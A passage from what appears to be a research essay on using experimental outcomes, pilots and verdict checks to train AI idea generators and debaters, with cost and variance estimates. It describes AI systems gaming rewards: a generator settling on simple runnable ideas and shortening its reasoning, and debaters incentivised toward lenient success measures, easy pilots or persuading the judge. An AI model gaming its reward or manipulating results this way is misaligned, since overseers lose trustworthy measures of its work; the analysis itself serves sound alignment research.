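In their 2025 execution study, Si and colleagues suggested using experimental results as rewards for generating ideas, or training a model to predict those results. Their 2026 system used experimental results as rewards.

The reward on Si and colleagues' language-model task was already a stand-in for the original goal, which was to reach a certain level of error as quickly as possible. To make every run take the same time, they stopped training after 25 minutes and rewarded 1 divided by the model's error. They didn't test whether the best ideas also helped larger models, which a laboratory would usually want to know.

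An idea that failed to run got a reward of 0. The unmodified program had an error of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from a separate search reduced the error to 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. Getting an idea to run therefore added more than 25 times as much reward as improving on the unmodified program's result to match the best one, so it's not surprising that the generator settled on two simple ideas. It also learned to reason less before answering, probably because long reasoning tended to produce ideas too complicated for the programming agent to implement.

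Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the generator its earlier results. They stopped because none of these clearly helped in the first rounds. A debate reward with the same structure would probably teach proposers to recommend whatever the laboratory's agents can already do.

The separate search made better use of the results without training the model. In each round, the model was shown earlier ideas and their scores, then prompted to produce variations on the successful ones and completely new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search found a way to reach the original error target in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. On a second task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course. A search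 can keep one excellent idea and discard hundreds of failures, whereas ordinary training rewards whatever does well on average.

### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

The third option is to train on verdicts and use outcomes only to check that the verdicts are still good, as Kenton and colleagues did with their mathematics answer key. A research laboratory could periodically pause training, have the current debaters argue about finished projects, and compare the verdicts with the known results. If the projects the judge endorses no longer do better than the ones it rejects, the laboratory would stop training or return to an earlier version of the debaters.

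Replaying finished projects avoids the 18-month wait, provided the models don't already know the results. In the running example, projects the judge endorses succeed 17% of the time, and those it rejects succeed 13%. To check the judge even once, the laboratory needs about 1,270 finished projects, half of which the judge rejected, for this difference to be twice its standard error. Detecting a small decline in the judge's accuracy would take even more.

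The check takes far fewer resources with pilots. Endorsed projects have a good pilot 48% of the time and rejected ones 32%, so about 146 pilots would be enough. The check would need about 270 short machine-learning experiments if good ideas succeed in them 60% of the time and weak ones 30%. At the 3.3 GPU-hours per idea that Si and colleagues used, these experiments would take about 900 GPU-hours, few enough for a large laboratory to repeat the check.

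Training gives the debaters less incentive to manipulate these results, because no update rewards them for a good pilot or a recorded success. Some pressure remains if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the debaters passes the check. For example, selecting the best of ten training runs by recorded success would favour a run that happened to learn to use lenient measures. But that is a single choice among ten runs, while an outcome reward pushes the debaters toward lenient measures at every update.

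Outcomes can also improve the judge without being part of the debaters' reward. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, adding measured results to the prompt improved predictions far more than additional reasoning did. In one setting, a model's predictions at low reasoning effort had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the actual results. Maximum effort raised this to 0.65, while adding past results at low effort raised it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with past results predicted better than the strongest without them.

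A laboratory could update its judge this way every month. As with retraining, it would be safer to use records of projects that the debaters didn't help choose.

### Choosing between the three

| | Corrected verdicts | Pilot results as reward | Outcomes only as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | None on average, if the finished projects are a random and recent sample | Depends on pilots still predicting final results | The judge's errors remain until a check finds them |
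| Variance | Almost as high as for outcomes alone | Much lower than for final outcomes | Low in training, but each check needs many results |
| Delay | As long as the projects take | As long as the pilot takes | None in training; none for checks on old projects |
| Incentive to manipulate | Lenient measures of success | Easy or exciting pilots | Persuading the judge, with little incentive to manipulate results |

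Corrected verdicts make most sense for short experiments, where a laboratory can measure new outcomes throughout training. For 18-month projects, they take as long to obtain as the outcomes themselves and are nearly as noisy. Rewards based on pilot results arrive sooner, but the laboratory should at least have someone other than the proposer design the pilot.

The laboratory could also use pilots to check the judge and a few long projects to check the pilots. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that even a few long experiments can show whether a short-term measure is misleading, though learning a new index takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. They also warned that an index usually works only for the kind of change it was learned from. A laboratory that has validated its pilots on new training methods would have to validate them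 again before using them to judge, for example, interpretability research.
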